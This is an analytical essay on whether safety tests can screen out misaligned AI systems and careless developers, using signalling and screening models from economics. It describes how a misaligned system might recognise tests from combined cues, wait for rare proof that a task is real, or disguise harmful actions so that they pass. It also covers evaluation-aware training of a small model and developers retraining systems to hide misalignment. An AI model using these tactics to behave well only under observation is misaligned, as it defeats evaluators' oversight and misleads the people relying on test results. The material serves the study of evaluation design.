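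Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with damages and ordeals*, distinguishes ordeals, which add a separate burden, from damages, which make the benefit itself less valuable. The AI test is closer to a damage because it places no separate burden on a misaligned system, but the system has to behave well some of the time on the real task too, which lowers the value of deployment. If R is 1 and there are five tests, deployment is worth 0.17 to the system on average, compared with 1 if it could always take the bad action. Tokarski finds that ordeals often serve recipients better than damages do, but an evaluator has little reason to protect a misaligned system's gains.

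Sometimes the threat of a cost is enough. Eyal and Herlitz cite the biblical story of King Solomon, who proposed to cut a baby in two when two women each claimed to be its mother. One gave up her claim to save the child, which showed that she was the mother, and Solomon never had to carry out the threat. A trick like this stops working once people know about it, but the AI test can still work when the system knows that most of its tasks are simulated, as long as any of them could be real.

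Chen and colleagues also caution that repeatedly running AI systems through simulations with altered memories might be wrong if the systems have welfare.

### Catching a system and constraining it

Imperfect recall affects misaligned systems in two ways. In what Chen and colleagues call the screening effect, some take the bad action in a test, so the evaluator can reject them. In the disciplining effect, those that pass still take the good action some of the time on the real task because they cannot tell that it is real. With an R of 1 and five tests, the evaluator rejects about 99% of misaligned systems, and the rest behave well 42% of the time after deployment.

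An evaluator may prefer to rely on one effect or the other. It expects to gain from deploying a system it knows is misaligned only if the system behaves well with probability above 1/(G + 1). The system is willing to behave well with probability at most R/(R + 1). If R is no larger than 1/G, these ranges do not overlap, and the evaluator can do no better than reject every misaligned system. For example, if R is 1 and G is 0.5, the evaluator needs the system to behave well more than two-thirds of the time, but the system will do so at most half the time.

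Now suppose that R is 4 and G is 1. The evaluator needs good behaviour more than 50% of the time, and a misaligned system will behave well up to 80% of the time. The evaluator could run many tests and deploy any system whose rate of good behaviour reaches a threshold just under 80%. A misaligned system would then do best by behaving well slightly more often than the threshold requires. If half of all systems are misaligned, the evaluator's expected payoff approaches 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it deployed only the aligned ones.

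The evaluator gets this higher payoff by letting both types pass, and the misaligned systems cause harm about one time in five. That might be acceptable for routine work. When a bad action would do far more damage than a good one does good, G is small, and the evaluator needs the test to screen out misaligned systems.

If a misaligned system would rather behave well on the real task than be rejected, tests can make it behave well without revealing its values. Suppose the good action gives it a payoff of 1 instead of −1, and the bad action gives it 10. If the evaluator requires good behaviour in nine or more tests, the system's best strategy is to behave well every time. It passes all the tests and then does what the evaluator wants, but only because it never finds out that the testing is over. Chen and colleagues treat a system that prefers rejection to good behaviour as the worst case. This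 is true for the evaluator's payoff, but such a system's values are easier to detect because it sometimes behaves badly in a test.

### When the evaluator cannot commit

These results assume that the evaluator commits to its rule in advance, as the regulator does in Tetenov's model. Without that commitment, the rule has to be one the evaluator will still want to follow after seeing the test results.

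Screening still works if R is no larger than 1/G. A system that fails a test must be misaligned, and the evaluator would expect to lose by deploying it, so the threat of rejection is credible. The evaluator must also run enough tests to trust a system that passes. If R is 1, G is 0.5 and 90% of systems are misaligned, the evaluator expects to break even by deploying a system that passes two tests and to gain by deploying one that passes three. As the number of tests grows, the evaluator's payoff approaches what it would get if it knew each system's type.

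If R is larger than 1/G, the evaluator has a credibility problem. It gains from deploying a well-disciplined system even after the system fails, but a misaligned system that expects to get the real task anyway has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which misaligned systems behave just well enough for the evaluator to break even on them. With an R of 4 and a G of 1, they behave well half the time. The evaluator runs two tests and deploys systems that pass both, along with one in five of those that fail only the second. It deploys about 30% of misaligned systems, and half of these cause harm. If half of all systems are misaligned, the evaluator's payoff is 0.5, whereas it could approach 0.8 if it could commit to a deployment rule in advance.

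The evaluator could also leave the system's memory intact and make the number of tests unpredictable. Suppose it runs from 0 to 99 tests, with each number equally likely. The system remembers its past tasks but does not know whether the next one is real. A misaligned system does best to take the bad action on its first task, so the evaluator catches it unless there are no tests. But in that case the evaluator has to deploy an untested system, and it would rather run a test first. Chen and colleagues prove that if the evaluator cannot commit to a testing plan, testing a system with perfect memory gains it nothing over relying on its initial estimate of how many systems are misaligned.

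### When the system has clues

Convincing tests of high-stakes situations may cost more than evaluators are willing to spend. Chen and colleagues' third proposition partly addresses this problem, because it holds even when the system has some information about whether a task is real. Suppose each task contains a clue that is usually but not always right. A misaligned system can behave well when the clue points to a test and take more risks when it points to a real task. But it must sometimes take the bad action after at least one kind of clue, or deployment would be worthless to it. As long as each kind of clue also turns up regularly in tests, the evaluator will eventually catch the system.

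This may take a great many tests. The table shows a misaligned system's chance of deployment, calculated from the payoffs in Chen and colleagues' model, when R is 1 and the evaluator requires good behaviour in every test.

| How often the clue is right | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 0.04% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |

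An evaluator can therefore make up for unconvincing tests by running more of them, if each one takes few resources. But the number needed rises quickly as the system gets better at telling tests from real tasks. If the system is right 99% of the time, 100 tests catch misaligned systems about as often as ten tests do when it is right 90% of the time.

The proposition no longer applies if a real task can contain something that never appears in a test. Chen and colleagues consider a system that has a probability q of finding conclusive proof that its task is real. A large number of tests will screen out such a system only if q is below 1/(R + 1). Otherwise, the system can pass any number of tests by behaving well until it finds proof. The limit on q is 50% when R is 1 but only 1% when R is 99. A system with a great deal to gain from the bad action has reason to wait for a rare opportunity, so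 the evaluator has to prevent even occasional leaks of such proof.

According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), differences in formatting, tools or the wording of instructions may each reveal little, but a capable system could combine them over time to reliably tell tests from real tasks. It might then recognise a long real task as real even if no single moment in the task would be enough. Kovařík and colleagues mention restricting real tasks to resemble the tests as another way to close the gap. This may take fewer resources than building realistic simulations, but it also limits what people can use the system for.

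### What the model assumes

The system has to understand the situation much as the evaluator does. It must know the rule and the number of tests, and it must believe that some tasks are real. If it thought every task was a test, it would give up nothing by behaving well.

Even a system that knows all the rules may have trouble working out the probability that it is being tested. Suppose there is one test, and a misaligned system behaves well a quarter of the time. On average, four runs of the procedure will contain four tests and one real task, so the system might put the probability at 80%. It could also reason that three-quarters of runs contain only a test and the rest contain one task of each kind, which gives 87.5%. Philosophers disagree about which answer is correct. Chen and colleagues consider only systems whose ways of forming beliefs and making choices fit together, so that at each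 step they do what they would have planned in advance. Other systems might behave well more or less often than the formula predicts.

The model also assumes that the system's goals stay the same from the first test through the end of the real task. If the developer retrains the system after approval, the test results are from an earlier version. Another assumption is that rejection matters to the system. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned system may be less disciplined if it expects its replacement to have similar goals. This would make the system easier to catch, but also harder to control.

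Finally, the evaluator must be able to simulate the bad action and recognise it. Chen and colleagues list three conditions for a suitable task: the evaluator can simulate it, the outcome matters only after deployment, and the evaluator can judge how well the system did. They give mathematical proofs as an example of work that is easy to check. But a proof written during a test is as valid as one written after deployment, so it may fail the second condition. Running a business for a year meets the second condition but is hard to simulate and judge. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the hardest to simulate and assess.

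Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned system could pass any number of tests if the evaluator cannot recognise every bad action. They give the system a third option, which serves its own goals but looks like good behaviour, such as a security flaw too subtle for the evaluator to notice. A misaligned system would then never choose the good action, because the disguised one is better for it and equally safe.

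A strict rule that rejects any system after one failure can also reject aligned systems, because they make mistakes too. An aligned system that makes mistakes on 1% of tasks has a 95% chance of passing five tests, a 37% chance of passing 100 and almost no chance of passing 1,000. The evaluator may need that many tests to catch a misaligned system that is good at recognising them. The evaluator could allow a few failures, but a misaligned system could then take the bad action that many times without being rejected.

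## Why developers with different motives may pass the same test

An evaluator that cannot disguise its tests has to rely on costs to the developer. Those costs separate careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones expect to gain less from the test, and they may well expect to gain more. A careless developer may earn more from approval, have more money to spend on getting it, or know a cheap way to game the test. Any of these can lead it to pass the same test as a careful developer.

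### Profit, gaming and wealth

In the earlier example, an entry cost of 60 keeps out only the careless developer, which has a 20% chance of an approval worth 150. But suppose skipping safeguards gets the careless developer's product to market much sooner, making approval worth 350 to it. Its expected return is then 70, so it will pay the 60. If approval is worth more than 450 to it, its expected return exceeds the careful developer's 90, and any entry cost high enough to keep it out will keep out the careful developer too.

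Cheap gaming has the same effect. In the worked example, gaming raised the careless developer's expected return to 105. If the developer games the test by training the system on similar questions, it will still pay an entry cost of 60 as long as the training costs less than 45. If the training costs less than 15, the careless developer's expected net return is higher than the careful one's, even after paying for the training.

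An evaluator can respond by making the test either harder to fake or more expensive. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that making a signal costly serves the same function as making it hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator sends a signal that a slow gazelle could hardly fake, whereas harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. An easily copied signal can still be informative if it is costly to send and honest senders can bear the cost.

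Under the C/R rule, a higher entry cost can make up for a test that is easier to fake, but only up to a point. In the worked example, a cost of 7.5 removes the careless developer's expected profit if it passes 5% of the time, but the cost has to be 60 if it passes 40% of the time. Above the tipping point of 60%, raising the cost can't make up for the weaker test.

Rosenstock also describes a model, built with O'Connor, in which players who have broken off cooperation can apologise. Cooperation can survive if false apologies are costly or hard to make. But the same players must meet repeatedly, and some must be willing to risk trusting an apology. A developer that wants approval for one extremely profitable product may not care about later dealings with the evaluator.

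Wealth matters because a developer has to pay the entry cost before it knows the result. To raise the money, a small careful developer might have to promise investors two units of future profit for every unit they provide now. It would then have to promise 120 to cover an entry cost of 60, which is more than its expected return of 90. A rich developer with the same prospects could pay the 60 from its reserves.

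Even if every developer can raise the money, a uniform cost selects those willing to pay the most, who may just be the largest. Suppose there are 50 small and 50 large careful developers, and the same numbers of careless ones. Approval is worth 40 to a small careful developer and 300 to a large one. As in the original example, it is worth 1.5 times as much to a careless developer of the same size. The chances of passing are still 90% for careful developers and 20% for careless ones.

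| Entry cost | Who enters | Careful developers approved | Confidence that a developer that passes is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | Everyone | 90 | 82% |
| 12 to 36 | Everyone except small careless developers | 90 | 90% |
| 36 to 90 | Large developers of both types | 45 | 82% |
| 90 to 270 | Large careful developers | 45 | 100% |
| Above 270 | Nobody | 0 | No passes |

Raising the entry cost from 30 to 60 makes a pass less informative and halves the number of trustworthy systems the regulator approves. A cost of 100 makes a pass conclusive again but still shuts out every small careful developer. Scaling the cost to each developer's size would help, although the regulator would need a reliable measure of what approval is worth to each one.

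### How beliefs sustain pooling

Careful and careless developers may all pass the same test, an outcome called pooling, even when passing costs the careless ones more. In Spence's hiring example, everyone could end up with the same education because of what employers believed about people without it. Similarly, developers might all pass a voluntary safety test because of what others would believe about a developer that hadn't.

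Suppose customers pay 200 for a system they know is trustworthy, 100 for one they know is untrustworthy, and 150 if they think the two are equally likely. Half of all developers are careful. A developer can choose a test of any difficulty d. Passing it costs a careless developer d and a careful one d/2, because the careful developer has less to fix.

Customers expect a test of difficulty 40. They assume any developer that has not passed it is careless, and they think no better of one that has passed a harder test. Careless and careful developers therefore both take the expected test. A careless developer ends up with 110, compared with 100 if it skipped the test, and a careful one ends up with 130. A harder test would cost them more without raising the price they can charge. Because both kinds of developer pass the same test, customers learn nothing from it. A safety commitment that every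 rival matches can become uninformative in the same way.

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, argued that some beliefs of this kind are unreasonable. Under their intuitive criterion, the receiver considers which types could gain from sending each signal that nobody is sending. If a type would lose by sending the signal even if it drew the most favourable response, the receiver should conclude that the sender is not of that type.

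Suppose a developer unexpectedly passes a test of difficulty 95 and receives the highest possible price, 200. A careless developer would be left with 105, less than the 110 it already gets, while a careful one would be left with 152.5, more than its current 130. Customers should therefore infer that the developer is careful and pay 200. Careful developers who expect this response will leave the pool. Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024), on signalling games, compares such a move to a speech in which the sender explains that only one type would have a reason to make that move.

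Once careful developers stop taking the test of difficulty 40, customers know that anyone who passes only that test is careless, so careless developers stop taking it too. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) summarise Cho and Kreps's result as one in which the least able type does what it would have chosen anyway, and abler types invest just enough to separate themselves. Here, careless developers take no test and earn 100, while careful developers earn 150 by passing a test of difficulty 100, which careless ones would gain nothing by passing. The criterion also rules out needlessly hard tests. If customers expected a difficulty of 150, a careful developer could pass a test of difficulty 101 and still convince them.

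### Where the intuitive criterion fails

This reasoning depends on the single-crossing condition. If gaming reduces the careless developer's cost to d/2, the same as the careful developer's, both types earn 130 from the expected test. A careless developer would accept any test of difficulty up to 140 for a price of 200. A careful developer would gain nothing from a test harder than that, so it cannot profitably distinguish itself from the careless one.

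The criterion can also fail when there are more than two types. Suppose there are also excellent developers, whose systems sell for 300 and who can pass a test of difficulty d at a cost of d/3. They take a test of difficulty 300, while equal numbers of careful and careless developers take no test and sell at 150. With only two types, a careful developer could stand out by passing a test just harder than 50. With three, a careless developer might take the same test in the hope that customers would mistake it for an excellent one and pay 300. The criterion therefore rules out careless developers only when the difficulty exceeds 150. Passing such a test would cost a careful developer more than 75, and it could count on a price of only 200. It would be left with less than 125, so it continues to sell at 150 without a test.

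Wolitzky explains that a stricter rule called D1, based on work by Banks and Sobel, also eliminates this pool. Under D1, the receiver rules out a type if some other type would gain from the unexpected signal whenever the first type would be willing to send it. D1 restores the least-cost separating outcome for any number of types in Spence's model, but this result also depends on single crossing.

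Another objection is that the developers who start testing may end up worse off. Suppose 90% of developers are careful and nobody takes a test, so every system sells for 190. A careful developer could pass a test with a difficulty just above 10 and earn almost 195. But customers would then grow suspicious of untested systems, other careful developers would have to take tests too, and the required difficulty would climb to 100. Careful developers would end up with 150, which is 40 less than when nobody took a test, so a developer that foresaw this might never start.

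The Stiglitz critique, which Wolitzky also discusses, is that a model should include any speeches players can make to change how others interpret their actions, as well as the responses to those speeches. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, uses several ways of choosing among outcomes, including undefeated equilibrium, and finds that the likelihood of pooling depends on the share of able workers. In the safety-test example, careful developers prefer pooling without testing to separating whenever they make up more than half of all developers. Pooling may therefore be most durable where most developers are careful.

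Wolitzky also describes a model by Denti in which the receiver has to pay to observe the signal. If everyone sent the same signal, the receiver would have no reason to pay, and senders who found it burdensome would stop sending it. In Wolitzky's two-type example, the stronger type therefore always sends the signal, while just enough of the weaker type don't send it to make checking worthwhile. As checking gets cheaper, almost all of the weaker type send it too. For AI, this would mean that nearly everyone could hold a certificate even if certificates were cheap to check.

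### Certificates that few users understand

A certificate that others can't copy helps careful developers only if customers know what it means. The preprint *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models a market for a credence good, something whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it. Users can see an AI service's price and speed, but may never notice some of its errors.

Two firms each choose to offer a high-quality or low-quality system. High quality reduces the risk of errors but makes the system slower and more expensive. A firm with a high-quality system can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it. If too few can, neither firm earns enough from high quality to justify the expense, and both offer low quality.

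Suppose a firm has 1,000 potential customers, and those who understand the certificate would pay 10 more for a certified system. If high quality and certification together cost the firm an extra 4,000, it would profit from them only if more than 400 customers understood the certificate. If only 300 did, the firm would lose 1,000 by choosing high quality.

The preprint identifies a "quality-trap" region, in which low quality from both firms is the only equilibrium even though society would be better off if one firm offered high quality. The intuitive criterion does not solve this problem, because the signal is already truthful but too few buyers respond to it.

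According to *AI as a Credence Good*, standardised certificates increase the share of users who can reward quality, minimum standards raise quality directly but bluntly, and liability for harm makes low quality less profitable. The trap should be less of a concern when a regulator that understands the test decides on approval, since the regulator can refuse a low-quality system without waiting for customers to do so.

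### AI help with imitation

AI may also make it easier for developers to produce convincing evidence. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* models people who use AI to produce work that demonstrates their ability, such as a job application. The evaluator sees the work but not how people produced it. AI helps less able people more because the work would otherwise take them more effort. A similar problem could arise if an evaluator relied on safety reports written with AI.

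Suppose a developer gains 100 from convincing an evaluator that it is careful rather than careless. Each unit of quality in its safety report costs a careless developer 10 and a careful one 5. Without AI, a careful developer can prove itself with a report of quality 10, which costs it 50. A careless developer would have to spend 100 to produce the same report.

Suppose an AI tool costs 36 to subscribe to and nothing per use. It can help with up to 20 units of quality. The only remaining cost of each of those units is checking, which is 1 for a careless developer and 0.5 for a careful one. Each developer uses the tool only if it saves them money.

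| Quality of report | Cost to careless developer | Cost to careful developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| 22 | 76 | 56 | 20 |
| 24.4 | 100 | 68 | 32 |

The careless developer uses the tool for reports of quality 4 and above, while the careful one writes its own report up to quality 8 because that is cheaper. Between those levels, each improvement costs the careful developer five times as much as it costs the careless one. Single crossing therefore fails, and a slightly better report is no longer convincing evidence that the developer is careful.

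If 70% of developers are careful, all developers, careful or not, can submit reports of quality 4. The evaluator is then 70% confident that any given developer is careful, which is worth 70 to that developer. A careful developer would gain another 30 by proving itself, but that would take a report of quality above 22, at an extra cost of at least 36. It therefore submits the same quality of report as the others, and this outcome is allowed even under the strict D1 rule.

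In general, *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* finds that everyone sends the same signal only if two conditions hold. Less able senders must gain at least as much from the average assessment as the shared signal costs them, and able senders must gain no more from full recognition than it would cost them to prove their superior ability. With the numbers above, both conditions hold if at least 64% of developers are careful. If fewer are careful, the two types send different signals, but careful developers now need a report of quality 24.4. This costs them 68, compared with 50 before the AI tool existed.

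Partial pooling is also possible. If the subscription costs 63 and half of all developers are careful, the shared report has quality 7. About 43% of careless developers submit it, while the rest make no effort to hide that they are careless. The evaluator can then be 70% confident that a developer with the shared report is careful. If more careless developers submitted it, that confidence would fall and the report would no longer be worth submitting for them.

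The subscription fee makes the tool worthwhile to careless developers before careful ones. With no fee, both would use it from the start, and careful developers would keep a smaller but consistent cost advantage. The paper finds that competition between providers of the same technology removes subscription fees and leads to full separation. But if the technology is expensive to develop, there may be only one provider, and it may profit most from selling to less able customers who want to imitate more able ones.

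The evaluator can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily help to produce, such as a supervised work trial. Able people have a greater advantage in producing this evidence. If the evaluator can demand enough of it that imitation is not worthwhile for less able people, the two groups will always be distinguishable. However, the paper describes cases in which a higher minimum capacity for such evidence leaves the evaluator with less information, because the AI provider responds by serving less able customers instead of abler ones. These results apply to safety reports only if AI saves careless developers more effort than it saves careful ones, which the paper does not investigate.

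### When higher stakes make results less informative

The models so far mostly assume that developers of each type are alike. In practice, some trustworthy developers will be bad at preparing for tests and some untrustworthy ones will be good at it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

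In the version of the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, a person's observed result is

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easily anyone can manipulate the result, and β is how strongly the evaluator's decision depends on it. Gaming gets steadily harder the more a person does, so each person stops when the next improvement is no longer worth the effort. People with greater gaming ability go further before they stop.

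Suppose a careful developer would score 70 on a safety test without gaming it and has a gaming ability of 4, while a careless one would score 50 and has a gaming ability of 30. Gaming adds mβ times this ability to each score. If mβ is 0.5, they score 72 and 65. If it is 1, they score 74 and 80, and the careless developer ranks higher. The evaluator loses information because developers respond to incentives by different amounts. If both had the same gaming ability, their scores would rise equally and the evaluator could subtract the increase.

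Under this formula, if gaming ability and the natural action are unrelated and vary equally across developers, the natural action accounts for 80% of the variation in scores when mβ is 0.5, 50% when it is 1 and 20% when it is 2. An evaluator who makes approval depend more heavily on a test may therefore learn less from it.

In slides for the same paper (2020), Frankel and Kartik say that gaming ability can include skill at manipulation, private gain from a better result and willingness to cheat. A developer that earns more from approval will therefore game more, even if it is no more skilled at manipulation than others. The single-crossing condition fails because people differ in two ways but the evaluator sees only one result.

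*Muddled Information* also shows that sharing a result with more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. If insurers and investors start to rely on a safety score that only a regulator used before, developers have more to gain from a high score, so they game it more and the regulator learns less. An evaluator that knows about gaming can give scores less weight. Frankel and Kartik find that committing in advance to give them even less weight than will seem justified once the scores are in can improve accuracy, because it discourages gaming.

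A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that higher stakes do not always have this effect. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares similar students who took the same standardised test either to assess their schools or to compete for places at top universities. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider when university places were at stake, as it would be if richer students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores also predicted students' university outcomes better than the low-stakes scores did.

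This result fits Frankel and Kartik's own qualification that stronger incentives may improve the information if the evaluator cares about whatever makes people respond to incentives. For example, students who prepare well for an exam may also do well at university. Whether the same is true of AI developers depends on how they prepare. Skill at finding and correcting dangerous behaviour is a good sign, but a developer could also raise its score by hiding that behaviour from the test.

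### Tests that change conduct

If the only way to pass is to build a safe system, pooling, where developers with different motives all pass, may be a success. A developer that cares only about profit will build a safe system to pass, and the evaluator may not need to know why. The earlier examples call a developer careful if its system is trustworthy, whatever its motives, so this developer counts as careful.

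Suppose a profit-seeking developer has an untrustworthy system and values approval at 150. The developer can submit the system unchanged, spend 20 to game the test, or spend 60 to make the system safe.

| What the developer does | Cost | Chance of passing | Expected gain before the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the system unchanged | 0 | 20% | 30 |
| Games the test | 20 | 70% | 85 |
| Makes the system safe | 60 | 90% | 75 |

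With these numbers, the developer games the test. If the evaluator reduces the success rate of gaming to 40%, the expected gain from gaming falls to 40 and the developer makes the system safe instead. The entry cost can keep the developer from entering, but it doesn't affect the choice between safety and gaming because it is the same for all three options.

When the test is meant to screen out careless developers, a high value of approval makes them harder to deter, but it can also give them a reason to improve. If approval is worth 250 and gaming works 70% of the time, making the system safe brings an expected gain of 165, compared with 155 from gaming. The developer is willing to pay for a higher chance of passing because it has more to lose by failing.

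Frankel and Kartik's warning about high stakes applies to effort that only improves the result. They contrast this case with economic models in which an employer uses rewards to encourage useful work, and they note in their slides that an evaluator should give results more weight if the effort is productive. A test can therefore be a good way to influence what developers do even if it reveals little about their motives.

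Motives matter again when the developer has choices that the test does not control. After approval, the developer may retrain the system, remove a safeguard or reduce the staff who monitor misuse. Suppose removing a safeguard would increase profit by 20, with a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 100. A developer that cares only about profit would remove the safeguard, because the expected penalty is only 10. One that also cares about the people the system might harm could keep it, even though both developers passed the same test for the same reason, to get approval.

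The same applies to uses that the test leaves out. If an evaluator tests a medical system only in English, a profit-seeking developer may correct dangerous advice only in English. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with incomplete contracts applies here too, because no evaluator can list every situation in advance. The more a system's uses differ from the test, the more its safety depends on what the developer does voluntarily.

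Rosenstock considers what it would take to show trustworthiness in this broader sense, using a definition from the philosopher Karen Jones. A trustworthy party is competent and treats someone's reliance on it as a compelling reason to do what that person expects. An evaluator can look for competence and for signs that a developer knows who relies on its system. Establishing that this knowledge affects the developer's decisions is much harder, and Rosenstock argues that nobody can detect intentions directly. For instance, a developer that discovers a serious fault a year after approval may be the only one who knows about it, and will have to choose between reporting the fault and continuing to sell the system.

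## Why good behaviour under test may not show good values

Most of the screening schemes described so far need untrustworthy systems to do worse in the test than trustworthy ones. On the most sceptical view, untrustworthy systems may do just as well. In the original worked example, an entry cost could not then keep out the careless developer without also keeping out the careful one, because approval is worth more to the careless developer. A pass would also leave the regulator as uncertain as before. If half the applicants are careful, half of those that pass will be careful too, however much the regulator spends on the test.

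### Indistinguishable systems

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem, that is, a question of whether a given kind of data could ever single out one explanation. An alignment hypothesis is a complete description of how a system would behave in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime is a testing procedure together with the finite set of interactions the evaluator can observe under it. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a cue that carries any information about whether it is being tested, even if the system does not understand what the cue means.

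Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent under a testing regime if every possible set of test results has the same probability under both. The tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. Otherwise, they can show only that the system belongs to a class whose members could all have produced the results.

The main theorem has three assumptions: the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, systems can act on cues, and at least two hypotheses match in everything the evaluator can see but differ elsewhere. No test within the regime can then tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test record depends only on the evaluator's procedure, the cues present and the system's responses to them. These are all the same under both hypotheses, so no rule for interpreting the record can do better than guessing.

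The price of the test doesn't affect this calculation, and asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. A larger budget helps only if it pays for different evidence, such as situations the test used to leave out or simulations with fewer cues that they are tests.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. Unsurprisingly, an evaluator can't tell two systems apart if they match in everything it can see. The theorem also doesn't establish how common such pairs are. An evaluator with good reason to think that only one system in 1,000 behaves well just for tests could still be very confident in a pass.

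Santos-Grueiro also limits how far a system's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the information that the cues carry about which situation the system is in (their mutual information, in natural units). If tests and real tasks are equally common,

V ≤ √(2I).

If the cues let a system guess correctly 60% of the time whether a task is a test, V is at most about 20 percentage points. At 90%, the limit is about 86 points. But a small V can still matter, because a system could wait for rare proof that a task is real, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

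In a simulation of this problem, a simple agent had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One version of the agent avoided the lava regardless of the guardrails, and another took a risky shortcut wherever guardrails were scarce. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the first version failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in the tests and 48% in use.

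One objection is that ordinary training favours simple behaviour and would rarely produce a system that switches between two policies. In response, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described real use. The model chose the correct label every time on new questions. Such a switch is therefore easy to build, but the result is weak evidence that one would arise by accident, because the training examples explicitly called for it.

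The switch also failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. Two-thirds of the model's outputs then contained no valid label, and the model gave the real-use label only once in the 1,440 attempts that called for it. An evaluator who rephrased the test would have seen erratic answers instead of a clean pass.

### Ability and disposition

The problem is less serious for some tests than others. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure whether a system could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which measure when it would try. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a system can help design a weapon, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it would resist being shut down.

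Evaluators can make a capability test hard to fake by first training the system on the task, which should remove any deliberate underperformance. This doesn't work for tests of disposition, because a system that does what evaluators trained it to do shows only that it is able to. Hubinger describes four kinds of test, each of which would mislead evaluators in different circumstances.

| Kind of test | What would make it misleading | What it can measure |
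|---|---|---|
| Observe the system without training it on the task | The system recognises the test and behaves accordingly | Ability and disposition |
| Train it with rewards, then observe it | The system never tries the action, so the training never rewards it | Mainly ability |
| Train it on examples like those in the test, then observe it | The system manipulates its own training | Ability |
| Study how it works internally | Not yet known | Possibly disposition |

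Hubinger expects the first kind of evaluation to become unreliable as systems improve. Some facts are easy to check but very hard to fake, so a cautious system could assume it was being tested until it saw such a fact. The third kind should stay reliable for much longer, because manipulating one's own training requires detailed knowledge of how that training works. But this kind cannot measure disposition, and researchers do not yet have a dependable method of the fourth kind.

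In 2023, Hubinger thought there was still time to solve this problem, because most systems could not have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried. Capability tests were therefore enough to show they were safe. That argument has since weakened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When a system is that capable, the case for releasing it has to rest on its disposition or on outside safeguards.

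### Discarding failures and training them away

Calculations about a test's accuracy usually assume that developers did not use the test to shape the system. Suppose a developer has many ideas for building a system, and one in ten would produce an aligned system. The test correctly classifies 90% of aligned systems and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 aligned systems pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every failure and starts again with a new idea, a system that passes is 50% likely to be aligned.

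Now suppose the developer keeps training each failed system until it passes. If the easiest way to pass is a small change that hides the misalignment, all 1,000 systems will eventually pass, and only 10% of them will be aligned. The evaluator sees the same result in both cases, but in the second, a pass doesn't make it any more likely that a system is aligned.

Retraining is not always so bad, because it may correct a system's values as well as its score. In this example, it would have to correct the values of about half of the misaligned systems that fail for a pass to be as informative as it is when the developer discards failures. Whether it corrects that many depends on how much easier the misalignment is to hide than to remove, and the developer cannot tell this from the test result alone.

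A costly pass requirement gives developers a reason to retrain systems that fail. Suppose building a new system costs 50, retraining an existing one costs 5, and retraining once is always enough to pass. A developer who discards failures has to build 5.6 systems on average to get one that passes, which costs about 280. A developer who retrains failures spends at most 55.

| | Discard failures | Retrain failures |
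|---|---|---|
| Chance that a passing system is aligned | 50% | 10% |
| Average cost per passing system, with no entry cost | 278 | 54 |
| Average cost per passing system, with an entry cost of 20 per attempt | 389 | 91 |

If approval is worth 300 and the test is free, a developer can profit either by discarding systems that fail or by retraining them. An entry cost of 20 makes discarding unprofitable but barely affects a developer who retrains, so it discourages the procedure that would have kept the test informative. A developer who can rehearse privately before each official attempt has an even greater advantage. Frontier systems are expensive to build, so their developers have an especially strong reason not to discard them.

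Discarding failures also works less well if the candidates tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and all of the developer's ideas work, and a 90% chance that none do. A system that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But if the first system fails and the second passes, the second is only 10% likely to be aligned, and if two fail before a third passes, the probability is about 1%. An evaluator would therefore need to know how many systems the developer had tried and whether the developer had retrained them.

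Passing a second test of the same accuracy would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 90% if the second test's errors were unrelated to the first's. Unrelated errors are plausible when the two tests make different kinds of mistake, but much less plausible if some systems pass because they recognise tests in general.

### Selection over many generations

The same process can operate across a whole industry when developers build new systems from the ones that scored well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this as evolution. Each simulated system holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and an alignment signal (its effect on the test score). Deceptive beliefs raise the score but have a negative true value. Systems that score well leave more copies in the next generation.

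In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start depends on the correlation ρ between signal and value:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

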